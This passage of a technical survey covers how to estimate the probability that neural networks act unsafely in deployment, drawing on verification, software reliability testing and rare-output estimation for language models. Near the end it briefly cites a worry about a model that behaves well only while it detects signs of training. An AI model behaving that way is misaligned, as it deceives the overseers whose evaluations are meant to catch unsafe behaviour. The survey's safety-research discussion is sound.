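
The calculation for the two-input robot needed the deployment probability of only one violating box, but most violating regions leave some boxes undecided. Suppose that another network for the same robot acts unsafely whenever the distance d is less than half the heading h. A verifier divides the square of inputs into 16 equal boxes, proves that two are entirely violating and ten are entirely safe, and leaves four undecided.

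The violating boxes give a lower bound, and adding the undecided ones gives an upper bound. By volume, the violation rate lies between 2/16 and 6/16. For the open space, where d has density 2d, the engineer weights the same boxes by their probability. The two violating boxes cover d below 0.25 (probability 6.25%) and h above 0.5 (probability 50%), so the lower bound is 3.1%. The table also shows the result of a finer division, with 128 steps along each side.

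| Surroundings | Bounds from 16 boxes | Bounds from the finer division | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distances equally likely | 12.5% to 37.5% | 24.6% to 25.4% | 25% |
| Open space | 3.1% to 15.6% | 8.1% to 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Crowded space | 21.9% to 59.4% | 41.1% to 42.3% | 41.7% |

Reweighting is straightforward for boxes that the verifier has proven safe or violating, because every input in such a box behaves the same way. It takes more care with maps that rely on sampling, such as those from ε-ProVe, because their 0.5% limit on the violating share of a "safe" box assumes uniform inputs within the box. If the deployment density peaks at ten times its average somewhere in the box, up to 5% of the deployment inputs in that box could violate the property.

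Boetius and colleagues use the input distribution to guide the search in PV, a branch-and-bound program that alternates between splitting boxes of inputs and computing bounds for them. PV always works next on the undecided boxes with the highest probability, because settling those narrows the bounds most, so it spends little time on inputs that rarely occur. It also handles unbounded inputs, such as the speed of the cart in CartPole, by cutting the range at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the outermost box has too little probability to matter.

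The program needs a formula for the probability that an input falls in a given box. Many standard distributions provide one, including mixtures and Bayesian networks, which describe how some variables depend on others. For jointly normal inputs, Boetius and colleagues add a linear layer in front of the neural network to turn independent normal variables into correlated ones. This could be useful for laser readings, which rise and fall together.

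In the January 2025 version of their paper, they report an average of 21 seconds on a set of ACAS Xu robustness problems that took SpaceScanner, an earlier tool, 33 minutes. PV also solved in under a minute fairness problems that another tool, FairSquare, could not solve in 15 minutes. It compared well even with ε-ProVe on uniform inputs, although PV's bounds hold with certainty and ε-ProVe's only with high confidence. (The certainty excludes rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which the paper leaves for later work.)

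This certainty applies to the calculation but not to the choice of distribution. Suppose a log of 1,000 readings fits a normal distribution, and the violating box begins six standard deviations above the mean. The calculated violation probability is about one in a billion. If a sensor fault sends one reading in 10,000 into the box, the true probability is 100,000 times higher, yet the log still has a 90% chance of containing no such reading. An engineer could estimate the rate of common violations by running the network on the log. The boxes are most useful for violations too rare to appear in the log, but estimates for these violations also depend most on the assumed distribution.

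Li and colleagues' 2026 method depends on the user's choice of distribution in the same way, and Marzari and Marchesini's filter only separates possible internal states from impossible ones. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning* samples whole operating scenarios, which requires a simulator but no formula for the probability of a box. This sampling suits a threshold of 1% much better than a threshold of one in a million.

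### Learning which inputs are realistic

In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) learn the input distribution from examples, because nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of data such as photographs. They train a flow model, an invertible neural network that turns random numbers from a simple distribution into realistic data. The model can also be run backwards to compute the probability density of any image. They designed it so that the images above a given density correspond to a ball in the space of random numbers, with a radius that follows from the probability the ball should contain. They then join the flow model to the classifier and use an ordinary verifier to check the combined network on inputs from that ball.

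They tested this on handwritten digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. One property required the classifier to be confident whenever it labelled an image as a 7 or an 8. Without the flow model, the verifier's counterexamples were noise. When the team restricted the search to the highest-density region containing 1% of the probability, the counterexamples looked like digits. These are more useful for improving the classifier, since noise images are unlikely to turn up in use.

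The 1% figure gives only a weak bound on the probability of a violation. If a verifier proves that a region has no violations, and the region has probability q under the learned distribution, then the violation probability is at most 1 − q, which is 99% for q = 1%. A bound of 0.1% would require a proof for 99.9% of the distribution. Abu Zaid and colleagues obtained their proofs for only part of the 1% region, because the verifier ERAN could not start from the full shape. ERAN and another verifier, Marabou, both finished within seconds on classifiers with up to 15 layers. But on a larger set of inputs, Marabou reached its 200-second limit, while ERAN needed 20 milliseconds. It is not known whether either could cover 99.9% of the distribution.

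High density is also easy to confuse with high frequency. The flow models start from distributions such as the Laplace distribution, which has its highest density at zero. For 100 independent Laplace variables with scale 1, the sum of the absolute values lies between about 78 and 125 in 98% of draws. The 1% of draws with the highest density have a sum below 78, so the "most typical" images are closer to the centre of the model's distribution than nearly all the images it produces.

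A proof that a region contains no violations remains true even if the learned distribution is wrong, but the region may cover less of actual use than estimated. If the region has probability q under the learned distribution, and the total variation distance between that distribution and the deployment distribution is t, the violation probability in deployment is at most 1 − q + t. With q = 99.9% and t = 2%, the bound is 2.1%, of which 2 percentage points come from the error in the learned distribution. Omitting realistic images from the learned distribution is more dangerous than including unrealistic ones, because the verifier never examines the omitted images, while unrealistic images lead to counterexamples that don't matter.

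The omitted differences can be subtle. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used heavily noisy photographs to test an image classifier that had been trained with added noise. The classifier labelled 57% of them correctly when the noise was added in memory, but only 10% when the noisy images had first been saved as compressed files. People find the two versions hard to tell apart. A learned distribution that looks right to a person could therefore give a very wrong violation probability.

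### Errors close to ordinary inputs

The main subject of Ford and colleagues is the distance from an ordinary picture to the nearest picture that the network gets wrong. They begin with a network whose errors all lie beyond a flat boundary, at distance D from the original picture. Gaussian noise adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ to each of the picture's n numbers. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it, and this part is itself normal with standard deviation σ, whatever n is. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t,

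error rate = Φ(−D/σ), and so D = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate).

For an error rate of 0.01%, the nearest error is 3.72σ away. The noise itself typically has a much greater length, σ√n, because it has a component in every direction. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n = 150,528, so this length is about 388σ. The nearest error is therefore about a hundred times closer to the original image than a typical noisy version is. The distance to the nearest error increases very slowly as errors become rarer.

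| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Share of the typical noise length |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 1.2% |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03σ | 1.8% |

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error by following the network's gradient. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, noise with a typical length of 31.4 led the network to label a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found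 an error at 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming that the boundary of the set of errors is flat or has any other particular shape. If the error rate in noise is 0.01%, at least half of all noisy versions of the picture lie within 3.72σ of an error. This distance is measured from the noisy versions, so the original picture may be further from an error. However, Ford and colleagues found a digit classifier, trained against small attacks, that resisted small changes without getting better at handling noise.

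A tiny violation rate is therefore no evidence that the violations are far from normal use. This effect depends on the number of inputs. For a robot with 12 inputs, typical noise has a length of only about 3.5σ, so an error at 3.72σ is roughly as far away as an ordinary noisy reading. The possibility that rare errors are close to normal inputs is a serious concern for cameras, but much less of one for a handful of distance sensors.

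### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Every probability so far assumes that inputs arise by chance. An attacker who can set the input freely needs only one violating input, so the violation probability is 1 if any such input exists. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. They also acknowledge that their method may miss counterexamples that occupy too small a share of the input model.

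Such misses are easy to construct when a network has many inputs. Suppose a digit classifier fails only if each of its 784 input pixels changes in a particular direction, some becoming lighter and the others darker. Under uniform noise that is equally likely to lighten or darken each pixel, this has a probability of 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶. The splitting program, with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰⁹, would report zero. A camera would not produce this pattern by accident, but an attacker who knows the network can calculate which way to change each pixel.

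Many attackers can only make small changes to an input that arises naturally. The relevant probability is then the chance that the natural input is in the violating region or close enough for the attacker to move it there. For the flat boundary, an attacker who can move a noisy picture by a distance a raises the error rate from Φ(−D/σ) to Φ((a − D)/σ). If the error rate starts at 0.01%, a shift of 2σ raises it to 4.3%, and a shift of 3.72σ raises it to 50%. In the 224 by 224 image, these shifts are about 0.5% and 1% of the length of the existing noise.

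The two-input robot is less exposed to altered readings. If an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.05, the first network's violating region grows from d < 0.2 and h > 0.5 to d < 0.25 and h > 0.45. The violation probability rises from 2% to 3.4% in the open space and from 18% to 24.1% in the crowded one.

Baluta and colleagues counted misclassified inputs to test two kinds of training meant to protect networks from adversarial inputs. By this measure, the protected networks were less robust than the unprotected ones. However, a network can have more misclassified inputs near a picture even when the closest one is farther away, so it can still be harder to fool for an attacker who can change the picture only very slightly.

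## What software in operation shows

Software engineers faced the same question long before neural networks, because a conventional program may also give wrong outputs on some inputs, and its users want to know how often they will meet one. The standard approach in software reliability engineering is to run tests in which inputs occur about as often as they do in use. Experience with this approach shows that which inputs trigger a fault, and the order in which inputs arrive, matter as much as how many inputs trigger it.

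### The operational profile

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, defines a fault's failure region as the set of inputs on which the program stops failing once the fault is fixed. The size of the fault is the probability that an input in actual use falls in that region. For a neural network, the failure region would be the violating region, and the size of the fault would be the violation probability. The size depends on how the program is used, not on the region's volume, so the same fault can be large for one customer and negligible for another.

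John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories did much to turn this idea into a working method. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) ask testers to choose test cases in proportion to their frequencies in the operational profile, which is software engineers' name for the deployment distribution. Testers record the running time between failures and continue until a statistical model shows that the failure rate has reached its target. In one example, a system had failed 98 times in 11 hours of processor time, with repairs along the way. The fitted model put the current rate at about 0.85 failures per hour, and below 1.47 with 95% confidence.

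Musa and Ackerman also let testers save time by departing from the profile and skipping repeated cases that are unlikely to reveal anything new. The testers then correct the measured failure rate, for example by halving it if they estimate that skipping cases made failures twice as frequent as in normal use. This is a crude form of importance sampling, with one correction factor for all inputs instead of a density ratio for each.

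Strigini and Littlewood report Musa's experience with a telephone system in which 20% of the operations made up 90% of the use, and 20% of the faults caused 95% of the failures. With equal weight on every operation, the busy fifth would have an average density ratio of 4.5 and the rest a ratio of 0.125, so a fault in a busy operation would matter 36 times as much as a similar fault in a quiet one. Musa estimated that working out the profile takes about two person-months for a project with ten developers and 100,000 lines of code.

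The profile used in testing never matches the real one exactly. Strigini and Littlewood distinguish three sources of error: imperfect knowledge of the real profile, simplifications made when describing it to the test generator, and chance variation in a finite set of tests. More testing reduces only the chance variation. In their example, a control program behaves very differently within a narrow temperature range that occurs 1% of the time. A hundred random tests have a 37% chance of missing that range. Testers can prevent this by reserving 1% of the tests for it, or by testing it more heavily and giving those results less weight afterwards.

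It is unclear how much a wrong profile distorts the estimate in practice. Strigini and Littlewood write that, in theory, it can make the estimated failure probability wrong by any amount between 0 and 1. Some authors claim that realistic errors usually have small effects, but Strigini and Littlewood find too little experience for a tester to know in advance which approximations are safe. The effect also depends on the required precision, since an error that barely affects a prediction of one failure in a thousand could make a prediction of one in a million worthless.

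### Why failures come in bursts

A profile of single inputs gives their frequencies but not their order. *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) showed that order can greatly affect how long a program runs before it fails.

Bishop examined 30 known faults in two programs that decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor. He plotted each program's failures in two-dimensional slices through the input space, around an input known to cause a failure. All 30 faults occupied contiguous regions, which he called "blobs", although many were angular or elongated. The slices could misrepresent a region's size. One fault affected only 1 in 10,000 uniformly random inputs but filled some of its slices completely, because it depended on only one or two input variables and those slices held them fixed at values that caused failure.

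There is good reason to expect contiguous regions, because a typical programming mistake, such as a misplaced boundary between two calculations, affects a range of neighbouring values. If the calculations leading up to the mistake are smooth, the inputs that produce those values are also neighbours. Later steps may remove parts of the region, for example when the program takes the larger of two values and the correct one is larger. Bishop acknowledges that his programs were fairly simple and that many of the faults were large ones that developers had already found.

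Neural networks should have violating regions of this kind too, though the regions may be thin and numerous. The outputs of most networks change continuously with the inputs, so a forbidden action that has strictly the highest value at one input also has the highest value at all sufficiently close inputs.

Earlier tests of the reactor programs compared two ways of generating inputs. When every input was independent and uniformly distributed, the chance of failure was the same on each cycle of the program. The second method changed each reading by a small random step per cycle, as readings from a real reactor tend to change. The overall share of failing cycles was very similar under both methods, but with the second, the chance of failure was highest just after the program recovered from a failure and fell the longer the program kept working.

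Bishop explains this with the mathematics of coin tossing. Suppose a program has one input, which moves one step up or down at random on each cycle and has just left the failure region. The probability that the input first returns after n steps is roughly proportional to n^(−1.5). The actual faults followed similar power laws, with exponents between −1.2 and −1.8. With an exponent of −1.5, the average time to return would be infinite, because very long excursions are too common. But real readings have a limited range, which a random walk crosses in about (range / step)² cycles, or 10,000 cycles for steps of 1% of the range. After that, the chance of failure settles at a constant level.

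In one of Bishop's simulations, the fault filled 10% of the input space and the input moved by at most 3% of its range per cycle. The table compares the results with independent uniform inputs, for which the average is always (1 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 9 cycles.

| Time since the last failure | Average further survival, gradual inputs | Average further survival, independent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Just recovered | over 100 cycles | 9 cycles |
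| 100 cycles | over 1,000 cycles | 9 cycles |
| Very long | over 5,000 cycles | 9 cycles |

If a program fails on 10% of all cycles but works for 100 cycles between bursts of failures, each burst must last about 11 cycles. Restarting the program during a burst would not help much, because the readings would still be in the failure region.

A long period without failures is weak evidence that a program is safe. If inputs were independent, 1,000 cycles without a failure would put the failure probability below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. But in Bishop's simulation, a program with a failure probability of about 10% would run that long on average if it got through its first 100 cycles without failing.

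The number of bursts depends mainly on the surface area of the violating region, because a gradually changing input has to cross the surface to get in. For the robot with two inputs, the violating region is a rectangle with 10% of the area, and the edges through which readings can enter it have a total length of 0.7. Suppose a second robot's violating region consists of ten separate stripes, each 0.02 wide and 0.5 high, that reach one edge of the input space. The violation rate is still 10%, but the edges through which readings can enter have a total length of 10.2. If readings wander evenly over the whole space in steps much smaller than 0.02, the second robot will start acting unsafely about 15 times as often, and each burst will be about a fifteenth as long.

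The speed at which conditions change also affects how often bursts of unsafe decisions begin. If readings move twice as fast along the same paths, the safe periods and the bursts both last half as long, so bursts begin twice as often but the share of unsafe decisions stays the same. Bishop gives the example of an aircraft that may fly straight and level for a long time without a software failure, then have one when the pilot has to abort a landing.

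The most useful of these figures depends on what a failure does. Strigini and Littlewood describe a spacecraft that loses one photograph each time its program fails, so its owner needs to know the average failure rate. If the first failure would end the mission, the time until the first burst is more important. If the craft can withstand a short interruption, the owner needs to know both how often bursts occur and how long they last.

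Strigini and Littlewood recommend treating a whole mission, or a whole phase of one, as a single test when its inputs depend on one another. A program that reads two sensors 100 times then has a single input with 200 dimensions. The violation rate over that space would be a very poor estimate of the probability of unsafe behaviour in a real mission, because nearly all points in the space represent readings that jump randomly from one moment to the next.

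### Moving to a different profile

When a program's use changes, its owner would like to adjust the old test results instead of repeating the tests. Bishop proposed a way to do this in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002). His method starts from a reliability bound for a program whose developers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure.

Suppose a fault causes a failure with probability λ per test. For it to cause its first failure immediately after T tests, it must have stayed hidden in all of them, so the probability is

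λ × (1 − λ)^T.

This is small if λ is large, because the developers have probably fixed the fault by then, and also if λ is very small, because the fault rarely causes a failure. The maximum is at λ = 1/(T + 1), and it is always below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. For a program that starts with N faults, the probability of failure on the next test is therefore below

N / (eT).

With 12 faults and 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.044%. The developers need an estimate of the number of faults but do not need to know where they are.

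The bound no longer applies if the profile changes, because tests under the old profile may have missed faults that are common under the new one. To adjust the bound, Bishop counts how often each block of code runs under both profiles, divides the new frequency by the old one for each block, averages these ratios over all lines of code, and multiplies the bound by the result. Suppose a program has a main block and two branches, all of equal length. If testers use each branch half the time, the scale factor is 1 however customers use the branches. If testers use one branch 99% of the time and customers use both equally, the factor is 17.2, almost entirely because of the rarely tested branch.

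Bishop tried this on one of the reactor programs with three input distributions: uniform, normal (favouring central values) and inverse normal (favouring extreme values).

| Distribution in testing | Factor for uniform use | Factor for mostly extreme values | Factor for mostly central values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| Mostly extreme values | 3.20 | 1.00 | 6.17 |
| Mostly central values | 114.86 | 345.97 | 1.00 |

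Testing with mostly central values left 6 of the program's 140 reachable blocks unused. When use shifts to extreme values, the 0.044% bound rises by the factor of 346, to about 15%. Uniform testing was much less sensitive to such changes, with a predicted maximum factor of 6.6 over all possible profiles. A distribution slightly weighted towards extreme values did better still, at 5.0. These results are a reasonable argument for using uniform inputs to find faults, because they reach unusual situations that a realistic profile would rarely include, but they do not make the share of failing inputs a probability.

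To check the method, Bishop measured how often each of the program's 12 known faults caused a failure under each distribution. He then calculated how the overall failure probability would change if testers removed faults under one distribution and customers used the program under another. This probability stayed below the rescaled bound whether use moved from central to uniform values or the other way. A second program, which calculates the performance of antenna arrays, had 28 known faults and two profiles. The factors were 1.1 in one direction and 3.8 in the other, and the results were again consistent with the theory.

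The method assumes that each fault lies in a single block, that every line of code is equally likely to be faulty, and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its block runs. Bishop calls the last assumption questionable. A new profile might run a block as often as before but with different values, and so make it fail much more or much less often.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, measured how often running a faulty block caused a failure for each of the 28 faults in the antenna program. This proportion varied between faults by a factor of about 100. Rescaling allows for such differences, provided each fault's proportion stays the same when the profile changes. The spread of proportions was very similar under a second profile, although some blocks ran ten times more or less often. This is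 encouraging, but it does not show that each fault's proportion stayed the same.

Bishop's method would not work for an ordinary feed-forward neural network. Such a network performs the same sequence of calculations for every input, so each block of its code runs equally often under every profile. The scale factor would always be 1, even if the violation probability rose from 2% to 18%. Only the values passing through the network differ, and execution counts do not measure them.

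### How much testing a low probability requires

Even with a perfect profile, testing cannot demonstrate the failure probabilities that some industries require. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Its average time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to observe one failure.

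Finding and fixing faults is not enough to meet the target, because each remaining fault tends to be harder to find than the last. Butler and Finelli use data from an earlier experiment in which the first fault in a program caused a failure on 98% of inputs and the sixth on 0.08%. If this trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Strigini and Littlewood show the same diminishing returns in data from Bell Laboratories. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to failure that the program had reached by then, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

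For a machine that makes ten decisions a second, the same target means a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per decision. The 3/n bound from a million samples without a violation is about a billion times higher. Multilevel splitting can estimate much smaller probabilities for a stated distribution, but nobody could check that the distribution matches deployment to fifteen decimal places. A proof that no violations exist avoids this problem, but only for the property it covers.

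The limit is less severe for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 1.3 years. They point out that the real-time systems they are concerned with are not usually like this.

Testing is still useful for ruling out failures that are far more common. Strigini and Littlewood cite the software fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch. The fault had a more than 1 in 100 chance of occurring on each mission, so 300 independent, realistic tests would have had at least a 95% chance of revealing it.

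### Weighted estimates for neural networks

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply the operational profile to neural networks that classify data. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the share of each cell that the network misclassifies, and weight each share by how often inputs from that cell occur:

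violation probability = Σ (probability of cell × misclassified share of cell).

They estimate the probability of each cell with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over every point in a data set and adds the bumps together. They make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, so that a single correct label should apply throughout each cell. Within each cell, they assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, which is much easier to defend for a small cell than for a whole precondition region.

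Their results let us compare weighted and unweighted estimates directly. In the first three rows of the table, the cells are equal in size and cover the whole input space, so the unweighted average is a violation rate for the rule that the label must be correct.

| Data | Unweighted average | Weighted by profile | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input challenge set by Siemens | 0.30% | 0.49% | 1.80% |
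| First synthetic set, two inputs | 0.80% | 0.83% | 8.00% |
| Second synthetic set, two inputs | 0.47% | 0.52% | 0.79% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10.7% | 3.7% | 2.35% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 23.8% | 23.4% | 8.53% |

If the weighted estimate is correct, the violation rate for the Siemens data is about 40% too low. The network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes. This boundary runs through the middle of the input space, where data points are also most common. For the first synthetic set, the profile is nearly flat and the two estimates are almost equal. For handwritten digits, the unweighted average is nearly three times the weighted one. The error can go in either direction, as the covariance formula predicts.

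The weighted estimates have problems of their own. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data come from the operational profile, in which case the error on test data should estimate the same probability for the two-input networks. For the first synthetic set, however, the test error is almost ten times the weighted estimate. One possible reason is the treatment of cells that contain no data. The correct label there is unknown, so the researchers use whichever label the network itself predicts most often. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts the whole cell as correct. (The image results are harder to compare with test errors because they also include mistakes caused by small changes to the pixels.)

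The published confidence bounds also look too narrow. For the Siemens data, Zhao and colleagues report an estimate of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.4899%. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would make the bound 0.88%. The reported variances may be standard deviations, since the published bounds would then roughly match the formula. Even so, the calculation treats the estimated probabilities of different cells as independent. The bumps used for the Siemens data are about 50 cells wide, so the estimates for neighbouring cells will usually be too high or too low together, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

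When a network has many inputs, there are far too many cells to examine. For the image data, Zhao and colleagues used another network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells, and examined only the most probable ones. They suggest examining cells until they cover, say, 99% of the profile, then assuming the network is wrong everywhere else. This assumption would add at most one percentage point to the estimate, which is acceptable for a rough comparison but far too much for a life-critical system.

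Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They start with a safety target for the whole vehicle, then use fault trees, which show how failures of parts combine into an accident, to work out what the network must achieve. This connects wrong outputs to actual harm, which a violation probability alone does not do.

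### Aircraft encounters

Aviation engineers already have detailed models of the deployment distribution for collision avoidance systems, including the ACAS family, to which the ACAS Xu networks belong. These encounter models describe statistically how aircraft move when they come close to each other, including their altitudes, speeds, turns and climbs. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built several from large collections of radar recordings of American airspace. The laboratory's models use Bayesian networks, so that a combination such as a fast climb at low altitude occurs about as often in the model as in the recordings.

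Engineers draw many random encounters from the model and simulate each one with and without the collision avoidance system. They count how many end in a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. If 2% of encounters end this way without the system and 0.2% with it, the risk ratio is 0.1. To find the risk per flight hour, the engineers also need to know how often encounters occur. With one encounter per 1,000 hours, the system in this example would reduce near collisions from one in 50,000 hours to one in 500,000.

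The violation rates for ACAS Xu measure something different from simulated encounters. The 2.65% rate for network 2_7 on property 2 gives combinations of position and speed that may hardly ever occur in traffic the same weight as common ones, and it treats each moment separately. In a simulated encounter, each piece of advice changes where the aircraft will be a second later, so the system can correct an early mistake, but a mistake just before the aircraft pass may be fatal. The simulation also counts each encounter only once, even if fifty pieces of advice in it are wrong.

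Like any profile taken from past data, an encounter model may not match future operation. ACAS Xu is intended for unmanned aircraft, which may climb, turn and cruise differently from the aircraft in older recordings. Engineers therefore need separate models for different kinds of aircraft and have to revise them as traffic changes.

### When the profile is uncertain or changes

One objection to all these methods is that nobody knows the deployment distribution of a new machine. Strigini and Littlewood largely accept this, noting that people often use new software in ways its designers did not foresee, and that adding one feature can change how often people use the others. A single usage profile may not even make sense for a word processor, because users differ so much that none resembles the average.

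Their main answer is to estimate the failure probability separately for each mode of operation, and then average these estimates according to the time spent in each mode. The robot with two inputs has a violation probability of 2% in the open space and 18% in the crowded one. In a building where it spends three quarters of its time in open space, the probability is

0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 18% = 6%.

If the robot moves to another building with the same two kinds of space, its owner only needs to measure how it divides its time between them. The probability equals the 10% violation rate if the robot spends equal time in each, because the two densities, 2d and 2(1 − d), then average to a uniform distribution. If the division is unknown, the probability lies between 2% and 18%, and reporting that range would be more honest than reporting 10%.

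This approach requires the probability within each mode to be the same in every building. A crowd of children and a crowd of parked trolleys might produce different readings at the same average distance, and the engineer would then need to treat them as separate modes.

Another answer is to keep measuring after deployment. Zhao and colleagues propose updating the estimated profile from incoming data and adding a program that detects sudden changes. The data need no labels, since the profile depends only on which inputs occur. As long as the network and the correct labels stay the same, the engineer only has to reweight the cells. However, cells that were too rare to examine before may now need testing, and the machine will have been receiving the new inputs for some time before the program detects the change.

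## Language models and the distribution of prompts

A language model's input is a prompt, which is a string of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) from a fixed vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is finite, prompts of a given length can be counted like the points on a grid, and one could in principle calculate the share that leads to an answer that breaks a rule. This share would be an even poorer guide to actual use than it is for a robot, because people would never write most of these strings. Researchers who want to know how often a language model misbehaves therefore start from a stated distribution of prompts, and in some recent work they take it from real conversations.

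### Random strings of tokens

With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. A random string is a jumble of word fragments, foreign syllables and pieces of computer code. Suppose, generously, that 1,000 tokens would make sense at each position. That gives 10⁶⁰ readable strings, or about one in every 5 × 10³³ strings.

A model that broke a rule on every readable prompt and on no other input would have a violation rate of 2 × 10⁻³⁴. Random sampling would not distinguish it from a perfectly safe model, because even a trillion random strings would almost certainly contain no readable prompt. If a model instead broke the rule on every jumble but never on readable text, its rate would be almost 100%, although its users would never see a violation.

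The uniform distribution also depends on arbitrary choices. Of all strings with at most 20 tokens, 99.998% have exactly 20, so the choice of maximum length largely determines how long the prompts are. The choice of vocabulary matters too, like the choice of units for a robot's sensor, because dividing text into different tokens makes different strings equally likely.

### Rare outputs under a stated distribution

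Webb and colleagues had used multilevel splitting to estimate very small violation probabilities for image classifiers. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) seems to be the first detailed study of this problem for language models. Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and estimated the probability that a model would give a particular target token the highest score as the next token. This was a harmless stand-in for a dangerous output.

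The eight distributions of prompts included hexadecimal digits, Spanish words, fragments of Python code, and capital letters following "He screamed:". Each token was independent of the others, so the English prompts did not form real sentences, though common words appeared about as often as in real text. For each model and distribution, the experiments used up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

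The true probabilities come from running each model on 2³² prompts, about 4.3 billion. The estimation methods were limited to roughly 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536, which is usually too few for plain sampling to produce the target output even once. The smallest of the true values are imprecise, because an output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, drawing prompts from a distribution that makes the rare output common. Suppose the target output appears only when the last two tokens of the prompt are both "zebra", and each token is "zebra" with probability 1/1,000. The target's probability is then one in a million, and 65,536 ordinary samples have about a 6% chance of including it. If the program instead draws "zebra" half the time in those two positions, a quarter of its samples produce the target. These samples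 are 500 × 500 = 250,000 times too common, so the program counts each one as 1/250,000. The average is 0.25/250,000, or one in a million.

A good sampling distribution is hard to find. One method estimates how much each token at each position raises the target's score, and gives higher probability to the tokens that raise it more. It treats positions separately, so it can miss a target that appears only when two tokens match. The other method takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts that give the target a high score, so it can find such combinations.

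Activation extrapolation estimates the share of prompts that produce the target without searching for such prompts. For 65,536 ordinary prompts, it records the activations (the numbers inside a network as it processes an input) just before the last step. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets. The estimate is the share of these sets that would produce the target, and it is accurate only if the two parts are independent. A simpler version fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

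The table shows the typical factor by which each method was wrong, calculated from the squared errors in log probability that Wu and Hilton report.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
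| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk did better on the largest model, perhaps because combinations of tokens matter more there. But even the best estimates were typically wrong by a factor of four to six, and that was after Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to other targets whose true probabilities they knew. An engineer estimating the probability of an unknown failure would not have this information at such low probabilities.

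Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a prompt that produces the target output. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns its input into 256 seemingly random bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate, at about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

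Wu and Hilton argue that an output that occurs once in a billion artificial prompts can still matter, because a model may handle far more prompts in use than in training, and because a shift in the distribution can make rare inputs common, especially if an attacker chooses them. They also worry about a model that behaves well only while it detects signs of training. They propose defining a distribution wide enough to include every prompt that could occur in use, and then estimating the probability of a catastrophic output under it.

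The strength of the guarantee from such an estimate would depend on the density ratio between use and the wide distribution. Suppose the preceding words typically make each token in a real sentence 100 times as likely as its overall frequency. A particular 20-token sentence is then 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ times as likely in use as it would be if tokens were drawn independently. The estimated probability would therefore have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰ to give a useful upper bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour in use. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing prompts from a separate generative model in future work, which could lower the ratio considerably.

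### Bad prompts and bad draws

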